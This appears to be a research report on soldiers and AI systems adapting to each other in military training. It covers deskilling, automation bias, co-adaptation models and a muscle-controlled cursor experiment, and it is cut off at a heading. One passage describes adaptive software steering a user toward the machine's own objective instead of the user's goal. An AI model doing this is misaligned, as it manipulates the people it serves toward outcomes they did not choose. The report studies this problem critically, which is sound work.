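# Human-machine teaming in military training: can soldiers and AI systems adapt to each other without either getting worse?

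## What it means for soldiers and AI systems to train together

Human-machine teaming is a military term for people and AI-enabled systems each doing part of a task, where the system has some freedom in how it does its part. A pilot may fly alongside uncrewed aircraft that choose their own routes, or an intelligence analyst may sort through images in which software has already marked the vehicles. Armed forces have long used automatic equipment, but the equipment now changes quickly, sometimes because of what its users do, and the users change their habits to suit it. The US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, counted over 1.6 million users in the first six months of its general AI platform, GenAI.mil.

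A unit that practises with an AI system for three months may get better at its job. It may also end up with a good system and worse soldiers, or with capable soldiers and a system that has learned their mistakes. These outcomes can look alike without close examination, so the terms and measurements need care.

### What counts as a team

*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a policy guide from a British and an American think tank, defines teaming as a military process with a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both human and machine. In one example, operators send a drone into contested airspace under rules of engagement, and their control limits what it does. The drone classifies targets without direct intervention, and its classifications change what the operators decide next. The definition excludes an artillery piece, because it produces no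 information or behaviour of its own that the crew must take into account. It also excludes fully autonomous systems, which people only design and start.

Other writers define teaming differently. Nurkin and Siegel (2023), in *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, list four elements: the human, a machine with a degree of agency, the interaction between them, and the interface they use. They include software with no physical form, whereas Kaushal and colleagues use "teaming" for tasks in physical space and "collaboration" for shared thinking. Holland, Whitaker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human-AI Teaming into Modeling and Simulation*, reserve "human-AI teaming" for near-equal partners who share authority over decisions. They also take a test from earlier research on teams, which is more useful than the label. To pass, a system must be capable of interdependence and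 have some autonomy. An AI opponent fails this test because it and the human are not doing parts of one task. Holland and colleagues describe such an opponent in the AlphaDogfight trial, where an AI pilot beat an experienced human pilot in a simulated dogfight.

In this report, "human-machine teaming" covers both drones and planning software, because whether a machine has a body makes little difference to whether soldiers keep their skills when they work with it.

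The idea of a loop that changes both sides is ambiguous, because a machine can change its behaviour without learning. A drone that turns left on its operator's order has learned nothing if it will respond to the same order in the same way tomorrow. Learning means that the response is different next time. Many human-machine teams have the loop even though the machine doesn't learn.

### Who is learning from whom

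In the simplest arrangement, a soldier practises with an AI system that doesn't change. Nurkin and Siegel describe planners at the US Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting who used large language models in war games to combine layers of information, such as regional economic ties, and then refined their possible courses of action. If the model stays the same throughout the training, any change in the team's performance comes from the planners or the scenario.

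A system can also learn from soldiers, who may supply demonstrations (recordings of a person doing the task), labels (such as marks showing which shapes in an image are tanks) or corrections to the system's output. At US Army Cyber Command, for instance, operators check the work of AI agents on the network and retrain them before operator and agent move on to their next task (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*).

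Soldiers and AI systems can also change at the same time. Under a US programme called Swarm Forge, elite combat units and technology developers are to discover, test and scale up new ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled systems. The units revise their tactics while the developers revise the machines, and each revision changes the conditions for the next.

Training a soldier and training an AI system are hard to keep separate. A soldier who spends a month correcting an image classifier is also getting used to it, whatever the programme's official purpose. A system that stays fixed for one class of students may be changed before the next. Soldier and system will probably both change unless somebody keeps one of them fixed. This makes research harder, because when both change, a better result does not show which of them improved.

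Military simulation normally sorts training into live (real people, real equipment), virtual (real people, simulated equipment) and constructive (simulated people and equipment). Holland and colleagues favour an extended scheme that treats adaptive AI as a separate actor. Systems that do not learn can stay in the old categories, but a learning system needs its own because it may behave differently from one exercise to the next, even when the equipment list is the same.

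### How armies train people

The US Army's training system is well documented, so it is the main example here. The Army's field manual on training, *FM 7-0* (2021), calls for units to be proficient in mission-essential tasks, weapons qualification, and collective live fire, in which a unit carries out tasks together, using its own weapons. Evaluators rate collective tasks as trained (advanced proficiency without significant shortcomings), practised, or untrained (the unit cannot perform the task).

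A chain of plans links individual training to collective training. According to the U.S. Army's *Training fact sheet*, a brigade commander issues annual guidance that sets priority tasks and the proficiency to reach, battalion and company commanders pick tasks that support those, and a "task crosswalk" ties the collective tasks to what each soldier must be able to do. Units then prepare, carry out the training, evaluate it and assess the result. The doctrine behind this process changes slowly. The U.S. Army's *ADP 7-0 Training now available* (2024) announced a new edition of the Army's basic publication on training almost five years after the previous one.

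Some jobs also require requalification, a repeated formal test that a person must pass to keep doing the work. Army aviators keep their rating through annual flight and medical assessments, and the U.S. Army's *DA PAM 600-3* also requires them to train and certify again whenever they join a new flight unit. An older manual for small-drone operators, the Department of Defense's *TC 1-611*, included a proficiency test every six months. These retests depend on the calendar or a new posting, so a software update would not trigger one.

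### How a model changes

An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training process adjusts until the model's outputs fit its examples. Developers can change it in several ways:

- Retraining runs the process again, usually on the old examples together with new ones.
- Fine-tuning starts from the existing model and adjusts it further on a smaller, more specific set, such as a few thousand corrected images from one theatre of operations.
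- Replacement removes the model and installs another, perhaps from a different company, behind the same screen.

Some systems also adjust their parameters during use, after every round of feedback. A system can behave differently even when its parameters stay the same, because someone has rewritten its standing instructions or given it new documents to consult. A soldier using the system may not be able to tell which of these changes has occurred.

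In a January 2026 memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, the US Secretary of War told the department to arrange deliveries so that the latest commercial models could reach its forces within 30 days of public release. The memorandum also calls for feedback from operators "within days not years". The 30-day limit covers only the delay after a release, so how often a soldier meets a new model depends on how often vendors release one. If that were four times a year, an aviator who is assessed annually could work with four different models between two assessments.

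A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to ensure that AI systems American forces depend on cannot be modified without prior approval, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). It also orders the rapid adoption of models from several vendors. Requiring approval prevents a company from changing a system on its own, but an approved change can still surprise the person who uses it.

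### How the person can get worse

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work during training. Medical educators use both terms, and the commentary *AI In Dental Education* describes never-skilling as a threat to students and deskilling as a threat to experienced clinicians. It also describes mis-skilling, in which people learn faulty reasoning by uncritically accepting wrong AI output. A private who has never read a map without route software and a sergeant who has forgotten how will both struggle if the software fails, but the sergeant may need only a refresher.

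Armies already know that skills fade, which the U.S. Army's field manual terms "task atrophy", and the remedy is repetition. A unit can usually spot ordinary atrophy from its training calendar, for example if it last fired its weapons in spring. But when an AI system does the hard part of a job, soldiers can lose the skill even though the calendar shows plenty of practice.

Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, gives a reason why people who train with AI may learn less without anyone noticing. Effort during practice can strengthen what people retain, so their performance with help is a poor guide to what they have learned. An aid that removes the effort may improve the immediate result but also remove the learning. Greengrass is writing about doctors and proposes a framework whose central hypothesis has not yet been tested. The reasoning seems to apply to soldiers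 too, but trials are needed to measure the size of the effect.

A person can also rely on the machine too much or too little without losing any skill. Calibrated reliance means accepting the machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept output without enough checking. It leads to errors of omission, as when an analyst overlooks a launcher because the software did not flag it, and errors of commission, as when an analyst correctly identifies a lorry and then changes the answer because the software called it a launcher. Some users instead ignore a system that is usually right. This problem gets less attention, but those users lose the benefit of the system's correct output.

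### How the machine can get worse

Feedback contamination happens when the people supplying a model's training data defer to the model and so add its errors to the data. Suppose a classifier labels a lorry as a missile launcher, and a tired analyst accepts the label because of automation bias. The image enters the training set as human-confirmed. The next version of the model is then more likely to repeat the error, and with more confidence, which makes the next analyst less likely to object.

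Over-fitting to one partner is a narrower problem. A system that learns from a single squad leader may work very well with that leader's phrasing, pace and preferred routes, and badly with anyone else's. This is acceptable in a civilian assistant with one owner, but soldiers change posts and become casualties, and the machine has to work for their replacements too.

The last kind of damage can occur even when the model itself has improved. Over time, users build a mental model of what the machine can do and when it fails. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and makes all 100 errors on night images. Its analysts have learned to check every night image and trust the daytime ones, so they catch all the errors. An update raises the classifier's score to 940 correct, with 30 errors at night and 30 by day. The analysts still check only the night images, so they miss the 30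 daytime errors. The team's accuracy falls from 100% to 97%, even though the classifier's rises from 90% to 94%. This update is far from compatible, because a compatible update adds few new errors in cases where users had learned to trust the old version.

### What to measure

It takes at least three scores to tell these outcomes apart: a team score for person and machine together, an unaided test of the person without the machine, and an unaided test of the machine without the person's corrections. Each has to come both before and after the training period. Here are invented figures for a section of analysts, in correct answers per 100 images:

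| Test | Week 1 | Week 12 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Team score | 78 | 90 |
| Analysts without the machine | 70 | 61 |
| Machine without the analysts | 72 | 88 |

A commander who sees only the top row will conclude that the training worked, which is correct as long as everything functions. But if an enemy jams the data link, the section's score falls to 61, nine points below where it started. The analysts also add less than they did at the start. The team beat the machine alone by six points in week 1 and by two in week 12.

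These six numbers are not enough on their own. The analysts' score might have dropped over twelve weeks even without the machine, because unused skills fade, so a second group should train without it. Such a group is essential for detecting never-skilling, because a rise from 20 to 45 among recruits with an AI system can look like good progress even when similar recruits without it rose from 20 to 65. To measure reliance, examiners need a test in which they know where the machine is wrong and count how often people follow it there. To test the machine, they need an answer key from people who have not seen the model's output, since otherwise a contaminated model can score well by repeating mistakes that are also in the key. A trial with an unfamiliar partner will also expose over-fitting that a solo test can miss.

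Such tests could fit into existing Army training. Weapons qualification assesses both individuals and crews, and live-fire exercises assess units. But a unit is rated as a team on collective tasks, so if it includes an AI system, the rating covers the system too.

Research on learning teams has often measured less than this. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) reviewed 77 papers, by most of its own counts, and found that about one in eight reported accuracy. The reviewers could not tell whether that meant accuracy at the task, accuracy on a particular parameter, or the algorithm's performance. A paper that leaves this unclear cannot show whether the human or the AI system improved.

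### Two words that researchers mix up

Kumar and colleagues found the vocabulary just as unsettled. Researchers call two-way change "mutual adaptation" (26 papers), "co-adaptation" (19), "co-learning" (17), "mutual learning" (13) or "co-evolution" (9), and sometimes use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably. Kumar and colleagues also treat these two terms as near-synonyms when they describe their search.

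*Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021) distinguishes co-adaptation, co-learning and co-evolution most carefully. In its account, co-adaptation happens over seconds to hours, and little of it is expected to survive a change of context. Co-learning takes hours to weeks, has learning as an explicit goal, and produces behaviour that persists over time and possibly across contexts. Co-evolution runs for weeks to years and may never settle. During co-learning, the partners alternate between adapting to each other, often without noticing, and communicating about what they have learned, which helps them retain it.

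From here on, co-adaptation means that person and machine each change their behaviour in response to the other, and co-learning means co-adaptation whose results last and can be reused in new situations. This definition of co-learning keeps van Zoelen and colleagues' criterion of persistence, which a later test can check, but drops their criterion of intention, which is much harder to observe. Neither term implies that the change is good. A related paper, *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch, Rauterberg and colleagues, 2021), defines co-adaptation as concurrent change in behaviour or mental models during collaboration, which includes cases where an analyst stops checking a classifier's output and the classifier learns from the uncorrected errors.

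Mathematical models, laboratory experiments, trials of human skill and studies of machines that learn from their users provide evidence on whether people and machines tend to get better or worse as they adapt to each other. Military exercises, accident records and surveys of operators add evidence from outside the laboratory.

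## Mathematical models of two learners adjusting to each other

Much of the mathematics of co-adaptation comes from brain-computer interfaces and muscle-controlled prostheses. In these devices, a program called a decoder translates a person's nerve or muscle signals into the movement of a cursor or an artificial limb. Users learn to produce signals that the decoder handles well, and many decoders adjust to those signals in turn. Moving a cursor is far simpler than the work of a military headquarters, so researchers can write down a rule for how each learner adapts and calculate how the two will eventually behave together.

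### Two learners and one error

Müller, Vidaurre and colleagues (2017) gave the first general formulation in *A mathematical model for the two-learners problem*. They model the person and the machine as two linear systems, each of which scales and shifts an input to produce an output. The two share a loss, a number that measures how far their combined result is from the target, with no separate score for the person. In every round, each learner changes its own behaviour a little to reduce the loss. A learner's learning rate is how much it changes in response to one round of error.

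In simulation, even this simple arrangement stalled with some settings, and with others the two learners failed to stay coordinated. Over a broad range of settings they converged quickly. This range depended mainly on the machine having a moderate learning rate, and little on the person. When Müller and colleagues had people control a cursor while the system distorted their movements, moderate machine rates again gave the best performance.

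### A worked example

A toy example, invented here and not taken from any of the papers, shows where these behaviours come from. A person has to move a pointer by one unit. The person sends a signal of strength h, the machine multiplies it by d, and the pointer moves by hd. The pair succeeds when hd = 1, and the loss is (1 − hd)². Both numbers start at 0.5, so the pointer at first moves only a quarter of the way. In each round the learners adjust as follows:

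- change in h = 2 × (human rate) × d × (1 − hd)
- change in d = 2 × (machine rate) × h × (1 − hd)

Any pair of human and machine values, h and d, solves the task if hd = 1, such as 1 and 1 or 0.5 and 2. The learning rates affect which pair the learners reach. For small steps, h²/(human rate) − d²/(machine rate) stays constant, and together with hd = 1 this determines the end point. The last column below shows an unaided test, in which a neutral machine with d = 1 passes the person's signal through unchanged.

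| Machine's learning rate | Final h | Final d | Pointer movement, team | Pointer movement, neutral machine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same as the person's | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 times the person's | 0.67 | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 100 times the person's | 0.53 | 1.88 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| One tenth of the person's | 1.49 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.49 |

The team score is perfect in every row, but the person whose machine learns ten times faster has improved by only 0.17, compared with 0.50 for the person whose machine learns at the same speed. People in this example learn only from error, and the fast machine removes the error before the person can learn much from it. This is a simple example of never-skilling. A person with a slow machine instead learns to push too hard, and overshoots by half when somebody swaps the machine.

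The size of the steps matters as well as their ratio. Close to a solution, each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 2S, where S = (human rate) × d² + (machine rate) × h². If S is below 0.5, the error shrinks smoothly. Between 0.5 and 1, the pointer overshoots by less each time. Above 1, each overshoot is larger than the previous error, so the pair moves away from the solution. If h and d are both near 1 and both learning rates are 0.6, either learner would settle on its own, since S would be 0.6. Together they make S = 1.2, and an error of 0.010 becomes 0.014 in the opposite direction, then 0.020 in the original direction, because both learners correct for the whole error at once. If the person learns slowly, most of S comes from the machine's term, which may be why the good range found by Müller and colleagues depended so little on the person.

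The model can also stall. If h and d are both zero, neither changes. If both start at 0.01 and both rates are 0.1, the first round raises each by only 0.002. The person sends almost no signal, so the machine has little to amplify, and its weak amplification gives the person no reason to send more.

### What effort does to the division of labour

In the toy example nobody minds working hard. Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, sets out a model, first published with Burden and Orsborn in 2021, in which effort has a price. The person's encoder E turns a target into muscle or nerve activity, and the decoder D turns that activity into a cursor position. With one signal channel, E and D do the same jobs as h and d. Each side now has its own cost, which is the squared error plus a penalty for its own effort:

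- person's cost = (error)² + λ_E × E²
- decoder's cost = (error)² + λ_D × D²

The two players, each with its own cost, form a potential game, which means that a single function (the squared error plus both penalties) rises and falls with each player's cost as that player changes its own behaviour. The players therefore stop adapting at the low points of this function. These points are Nash equilibria, where neither player can lower its own cost by changing alone.

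With a target of size 1 and the same penalty λ on both sides, the players settle at E = D = √(1 − λ), or at the same values with both signs reversed. The cursor stops short of the target, at 1 − λ of the distance. In a simulation with ten signal channels and λ = 0.25, it approached three quarters of the distance. If λ is 1 or more, the penalty outweighs the gain from any effort, so E and D both settle at zero.

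The penalties now determine how the work is divided, as the learning rates did in the toy example. In 100 simulated runs, Madduri gave the person twice the decoder's learning rate, and both still arrived at the predicted point. If the penalties differ, the equations imply that λ_E × E² = λ_D × D² once both stop adjusting. So if the penalty on the machine's effort is a tenth of the penalty on the person's, the machine's share settles at about 3.2 times the person's, whatever their relative learning rates, as long as they converge. A developer can therefore leave more of the work to the trainee by raising the penalty on the machine's effort, though some error will remain. Madduri later tried such penalties on people who steered a cursor using their forearm muscles.

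The model also gives limits on learning rates. When the penalty λ is 0.5, both rates must lie between 0 and 1, and convergence is fastest when both are 0.5. Each learner's limit is independent of the other's rate only at this penalty, where the terms linking the two learners cancel out near the solution. If the rates are equal, their upper limit falls from 1 towards 0.5 as the penalty decreases from 0.5 towards zero. The limit in the toy example is also 0.5.

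The models so far assume that person and machine share the same goals, apart from saving effort. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) examines the case where their goals differ. One of the machine learning rules it tested steered the interaction to the machine's optimum, even though the person kept responding optimally to the penalties they observed. A review, *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control* (Madduri, Burden and Orsborn, 2023), adds that the ratio of the two adaptation rates can determine who in effect leads and who follows, and so which equilibrium the pair reaches. An analyst who wants correct answers could face the same problem with software that a vendor has tuned to keep its rejection rate low. The analyst might adapt sensibly at every step and still reach the outcome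 that best serves the software's objective.

### A machine that expects its user to learn

A decoder fitted to a user's current behavior becomes slightly wrong as the user adjusts to it. In *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces*, Merel, Fox and colleagues (2013) tried to make the decoder account for this adjustment. In their simulation, a user follows a target through three-dimensional space using nerve signals. The user and the decoder each estimate the other's current settings from past data, giving older data less weight, and then choose their best response.

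The modified decoder looks one step ahead. It estimates how the user now encodes movements, calculates its best settings, predicts how the user will retune in response, and then adjusts to that predicted user. Over 20 simulated runs, this decoder could reduce error faster than the ordinary one. The gain seemed likely to be largest for users who were unsure about the decoder and tolerated large changes in it. Looking more than one step ahead did no better than looking one ahead, and sometimes did worse than not looking ahead at all.

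This idea is attractive for a training system, which could in principle adapt to the skill a soldier is predicted to have next month. However, the simulated user is an ideal learner who always estimates correctly and responds optimally. Merel and colleagues left open how well the method would work with experimental data. The decoder's objective also does not favour a more skilled user. The decoder anticipates learning to reduce tracking error, and if a user who did very little produced the lowest error, it would anticipate that too.

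### A model of a military team

Clara Maathuis, of the Open University of the Netherlands, and Kasper Cools, of the Belgian Royal Military Academy, have built a model for military use. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, use system dynamics, a method that represents a system as stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity with a level, like water in a tank, and a flow is the rate at which it fills or drains. They have six stocks:

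| Stock | Pushes it up | Pushes it down | Rate of change, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expertise, H | Feedback from the AI | Workload | α₁F_HA − β₁C |
| AI competence, A | Feedback from the human | Uncertainty in the environment, σ | α₂F_AH − β₂σ |
| Shared situation awareness, S | Updates that synchronise the two | Gaps in what each observes | γ₁F_sync − γ₂Δ_obs |
| Trust calibration, T | The AI's performance compared with the human's | A term meant to curb reliance on poorly justified advice | δ₁PG − δ₂EQ |
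| AI authority, U | Trust and shared awareness | Uncertainty | k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ |
| Cognitive load, C | Incoming tasks | The share of work still done by hand | θ₁TR − θ₂(1 − U) |

The Greek letters and the k's are weights that set how strongly each influence acts.

Five feedback loops connect the stocks. Two are self-reinforcing. Better explanations from the AI speed up learning on both sides, and an AI that performs above expectations gains authority, which brings in more data and improves it further. The other three act as restraints. Rising uncertainty reduces the AI's authority. More authority leads to more supervision, with extra reviews and demands for explanation. When the human's workload passes a safety threshold, the system cuts the AI's authority and the flow of tasks.

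Maathuis and Cools tested the model on a legal assessment that commanders must make before an attack, weighing the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage. A planner and an AI system work on it together for one simulated hour. On scales from 0 to 1, the planner's expertise starts at 0.50, the AI's competence at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25, trust at 0.40, the AI's authority at 0.20, workload at 0.30 and uncertainty at 0.35. For about half an hour, expertise, competence and awareness rise together, and authority increases gradually. Then trust collapses, authority falls, and the balance score turns negative. The score is positive for only 44% of the planning window, so the assessment fails and the planners would have to delay, abort or reconsider.

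### Checking the military model

Maathuis and Cools chose the starting values and weights to describe a hypothetical case and did not fit them to observations of any team, so the 44% is not an estimate of how real teams would perform. Because they give only the three weights in the authority equation (0.45, 0.35 and 0.25) and don't print the formula for the score, readers can't reproduce the figure from the article alone.

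They take the model to be supported because it reproduces behaviour expected from doctrine, such as the AI losing authority under uncertainty. But they built that behaviour in with the term −k₃σ, so the simulation couldn't have shown uncertainty raising authority. They also attribute the collapse to high uncertainty but describe results for only one level of it. A run at a lower level would be the natural comparison.

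Some of the printed equations contradict their descriptions. In the workload equation, θ₂(1 − U) is meant to represent the relief from handing work to the AI, but 1 − U is the share still done by hand. Because the term is subtracted, a planner who does everything alone (U = 0) gets the greatest relief, and one who delegates everything (U = 1) gets none.

Reversing the sign would fix this but expose a problem in one of the brakes. When an overloaded planner triggers the safety threshold, the system takes authority away from the AI, which gives the planner more work. The brake would then protect the planner only by slowing the flow of tasks.

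The trust equation may have a similar fault. Maathuis and Cools don't define EQ, but the scenario has a variable called explanation quality, set at 0.75. If EQ is that variable, better explanations lower trust. This steady loss of trust could by itself cause the collapse that ends the favourable part of the simulation, unless the code differs from the printed equations. In the authority equation, authority depends heavily on trust. At an uncertainty of 0.35, authority can fall only when 0.45T + 0.35S drops below 0.0875, about a third of that sum's opening value.

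The model's omissions matter more for training than any of these signs. Only workload lowers human expertise in the model, so it cannot show deskilling. If a planner left every assessment to the AI for a year, the equations would still show the planner's expertise rising throughout, given regular feedback and a light workload. The model also cannot show feedback contamination as long as the feedback term stays positive, because human feedback then only improves the AI.

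### Adding loss of practice

The smallest fix is to subtract a term λUH from the growth of expertise, so that people lose skill in proportion to both the AI's share of the work and their current skill. Suppose feedback and workload together give a constant gain that just holds expertise (H) at 0.50 while the AI's authority (U) is 0.20. If authority then rises to 0.80 and nothing else changes, expertise settles at 0.125. In this example, λ affects only how long the fall takes. The fall would hardly be noticeable within an hour of planning, but it might be over a year of such sessions.

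The correction to the model also creates a sixth feedback loop. As human expertise falls, the AI performs better relative to the human, so trust in the AI rises, the AI gains authority, and human expertise falls faster. In the original model, a widening gap between the AI and the human appears to be an improvement.

The toy example changes just as much when the person forgets 1% of h in every round. The pair starts out perfect, at h = d = 1, and both learners have a rate of 0.1. The machine makes up part of each small loss before the person can relearn it. After a little over 400 rounds, h has fallen back to 0.5, where the untrained person began, and d is nearly 2, yet the pointer has never been more than 3% short. If the machine is instead frozen at d = 1, the person keeps seeing the error and h settles at 0.95. The team is then slightly less accurate, at about 5% short, but the person stays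 nearly fully skilled.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, worked out the effects of lost practice more fully. In their model, a learner has a skill level between 0 and 1 and delegates a fraction p of tasks to an AI. The learner gains skill from errors on tasks done alone and loses it when delegating, with Δ as the strength of decay relative to learning. If p never changes, skill always settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). With Δ = 2, their standard value, skill settles at 0.67 for someone who delegates a fifth of the work, 0.33 for half and 0.11 for four fifths.

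People don't usually hold delegation constant, though. In the full model, the share of tasks delegated, p, rises when the AI does better than the learner working alone and falls when it does worse. The model then has two stable end states, full skill with no delegation and no skill with total delegation. If two trainees each have a skill of 0.5, equal to the AI's, and Δ = 2, the boundary between these outcomes is at one third of tasks delegated. A trainee who starts by delegating 30% ends up fully skilled, while one who starts at 37% ends up with no skill. A more capable AI lowers the boundary, so a given trainee can lose all skill after starting with less delegation. It also lengthens the period in which delegation looks like an improvement.

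If anything like this held for soldiers, the first weeks with a new system would matter more than later ones, and novices would need stricter limits on its use than experts. But Huang and Vishnoi describe their model as a guide to qualitative behaviour and did not calibrate it to human data. The end states of zero and total delegation also assume a learner who keeps shifting toward whatever performs better. Armies set training schedules, and a commander who orders that half of all assessments be done by hand fixes p, which removes the tipping point.

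### From equations to evidence

Models like these can show that an outcome is possible and what conditions it requires. The toy example refutes the claim that a perfect team score proves the person has learned, without an experiment, because one valid counterexample is enough. The models can also reveal causes that intuition might miss, such as two learners who are each stable alone but unstable together. Estimating how large these effects are in a real unit requires measurements as well as equations.

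The measurements these models need are hard to get. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) fitted a practice-loss equation to published findings on students, doctors, users of satellite navigation and airline pilots. For each group they took one observed decline and chose the forgetting rate that reproduced it. A curve with one adjustable rate can pass through almost any single point, and they acknowledge that such a fit leaves no data to test the model with. For the pilots they also had to treat a 38% failure rate on certain tasks as a 38% loss of average ability. Their larger test, on school mathematics scores in 15 countries, fits well, but it uses internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and many other things changed in those countries as the internet spread.

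The choice of learning equation can determine whether a model predicts that people will recover lost skill, before any data are collected. In the model of Park and colleagues, learning depends on existing skill, so a person who has lost nearly all of it relearns extremely slowly, and dependence on AI is close to irreversible. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) also combines learning with atrophy, but there even AI-assisted work adds skill in proportion to what is missing, so people with the least skill gain the most from each task. Both assumptions sound reasonable, but the first implies that a deskilled analyst may be unable to do the job for years, and the second that a refresher course would be enough. Testing which is right would require taking the AI away and measuring the same people's skill repeatedly as they practise without it.

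De Santis (2021) points out in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* that models of interfaces also generally assume the user's intention is known and the task's goal is defined. These assumptions are reasonable when the target is a dot on a screen, but a military unit will rarely meet them. A squad leader's intention has to be inferred, and the right answer to an intelligence question may not emerge for months, if ever. De Santis's own model does not need a known goal, because the person and interface adapt to make their exchange of signals more efficient. However, a headquarters could communicate efficiently with an AI system and still make the wrong decision.

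## Experiments that vary how fast or how abruptly the machine changes

Engineers at the University of Washington tested the effect of how fast a machine changes by having people steer a cursor with their forearm muscles. Madduri describes the experiment in the same 2024 thesis that sets out the effort model. *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) reports that the experiment has since been published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and was funded by Meta Reality Labs Research and the US National Science Foundation.

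### A cursor steered by forearm muscles

Fourteen volunteers, with an average age of 23 and no known movement disorders, each wore a patch of 64 electrodes on one forearm and tried to keep a blue dot on a red target that moved unpredictably around a screen. The decoder multiplied the 64 muscle signals by a grid of weights to set the dot's horizontal and vertical speed. Each five-minute trial began with random weights, so people often had little control at first.

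About every 20 seconds, the program worked out which decoder would have done best over the previous 20 seconds, on the assumption that the person had meant to head straight for the target throughout. It then moved part of the way towards that decoder:

- new decoder = α × old decoder + (1 − α) × best-fitting decoder

In the slow condition α was 0.75, so the decoder moved a quarter of the way at each update. In the fast condition α was 0.25, so it moved three quarters of the way. After five updates, the random starting weights still made up 24% of the slow decoder and 0.1% of the fast one. Both decoders updated equally often, so "fast" means larger changes at each update, and the experiment didn't test the effect of more frequent updates.

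Madduri also varied two other settings, the penalty on the decoder's effort (100 or 1,000) and the random starting weights (two sets per person). That makes eight combinations in all. Everyone did each combination twice, in shuffled order, so each person's results could be compared across settings.

### Performance under fast re-fitting

The main measure was the distance between dot and target, compared between the first and last 30 seconds of a trial. It fell significantly overall, and it fell more with the slow decoder (p = 0.0001). With 14 people, the test Madduri used can produce a p-value that low only if all 14 differ in the same direction, which would happen by chance 2 times in 16,384. So every participant improved more with the slow decoder. The corresponding effect size, a rank correlation, is 1, the highest possible, but it measures only how consistent the effect was across people.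 The thesis plots the size of the difference without printing the averages.

Slower machine adaptation isn't always better, though. In pilot tests, Madduri also tried α = 0.5, which did about as well as 0.75. Only the fastest setting harmed control. This fits Müller and colleagues' finding that moderate rates of machine adaptation work best.

One possible cause is noise in the muscle signals, which has little to do with how fast people learn. Madduri suggests that a slow decoder is less affected by random fluctuations, and a rough calculation supports this. If each best-fitting decoder contains independent random error, the formula's averaging leaves (1 − α)/(1 + α) of the error's variance, which is 14% for the slow decoder and 60% for the fast one. A separate study of muscle control, *Model and experiments to optimize co-adaptation in a simplified myoelectric control system*, also found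 in simulation that higher rates of machine adaptation amplified noise, while a low rate made adaptation slow and incomplete. A variable rate combined the advantages of both. If noise is the main problem, a developer could keep a fast schedule by fitting each update to more data.

### Whether users changed their own strategy less

Madduri also estimated each person's strategy, using a regression that related the 64 muscle signals to the target's position and speed and to the dot's errors in both. The regression was run on every 20-second stretch, and its coefficients are the estimated encoder. Madduri measured how much a person adapted by how much their encoder changed from the start of a trial to the end. Encoders changed less with the fast decoder (p < 0.001, which requires that at least 11 of the 14 people showed this pattern). Madduri took this as a sign that the decoder may have changed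 too fast for users to match.

Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, disputes that reading. He proves that two different histories of user behaviour can yield identical estimates, because changes in behaviour can cancel out within each 20-second window, so a person who is adapting can look as if they aren't. He also argues that the estimates can shift while the person stays the same, because a changing decoder alters the situations the person has to respond to. His proof doesn't establish this second claim. The unchanging user in it responds in exact proportion to what they see, so the regression gives the same answer every time.

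Real people may not respond so neatly, and then the second claim can hold. For example, a hypothetical person's muscle signal might match the error up to one unit and stay at one for any larger error. A straight line fitted to this behaviour has a slope of 1 when the dot is half a unit off to either side, and 0.5 when it is two units off. If the errors shrink from two units to half a unit in a slow trial, the estimate doubles even though the person's rule hasn't changed. If the errors stay near two units in a fast trial, the estimate stays near 0.5. That would reproduce Madduri's result without any difference in learning.

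Errors in the middle and at the end of trials were lower in the second block of eight than in the first (p < 0.05). The decoder restarted from random weights in every trial, so the improvement must have come from the participants' learning. But everyone had practised with both decoders by then, so their learning can't be attributed to either one.

Researchers could settle this by training one group with the fast decoder and another with the slow one, then testing both on the same frozen decoder, which would be the closest thing to an unaided test. Waggoner suggests either adding small random changes to the decoder, to help separate the person's response from the machine's influence, or running longer experiments with fewer restarts. *Feature Selection and Decoder Design for Closed-loop Neural Interface Learning* (Li, 2026), a later thesis from the same laboratory, concludes that the decoder's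 settings strictly govern how fast users learn. Its experiment used a harder task that combined tracking with discrete commands, but had only seven participants.

So the evidence that fast re-fitting worsened performance is solid, while the claim that users adapted less is plausible but unproven. Even if both are right, this case differs from the toy example, where the team score was perfect despite the never-skilling. Here the fast machine left more error, so a supervisor watching only the team score would have noticed a problem.

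### Moving effort from the machine to the person

The penalty on the decoder's effort had the effect the model predicted. With the high penalty, decoder weights were smaller (p < 0.001) and people's estimated effort was larger (p < 0.05), while tracking improved about as much as with the low penalty (p = 0.33).

With the low penalty, the same muscle activity moved the dot faster. Some people relaxed and kept the dot's speed about the same, some worked as hard as before and went faster, and others did a bit of both. The estimates of effort come from the same regression that Waggoner criticises. The dot's speed doesn't depend on that regression, and it differed clearly between the two penalties (p < 0.001). If a training system hands back part of the work, some soldiers might take it up and others might just accept a slower result.

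### Games in which the machine selects the outcome

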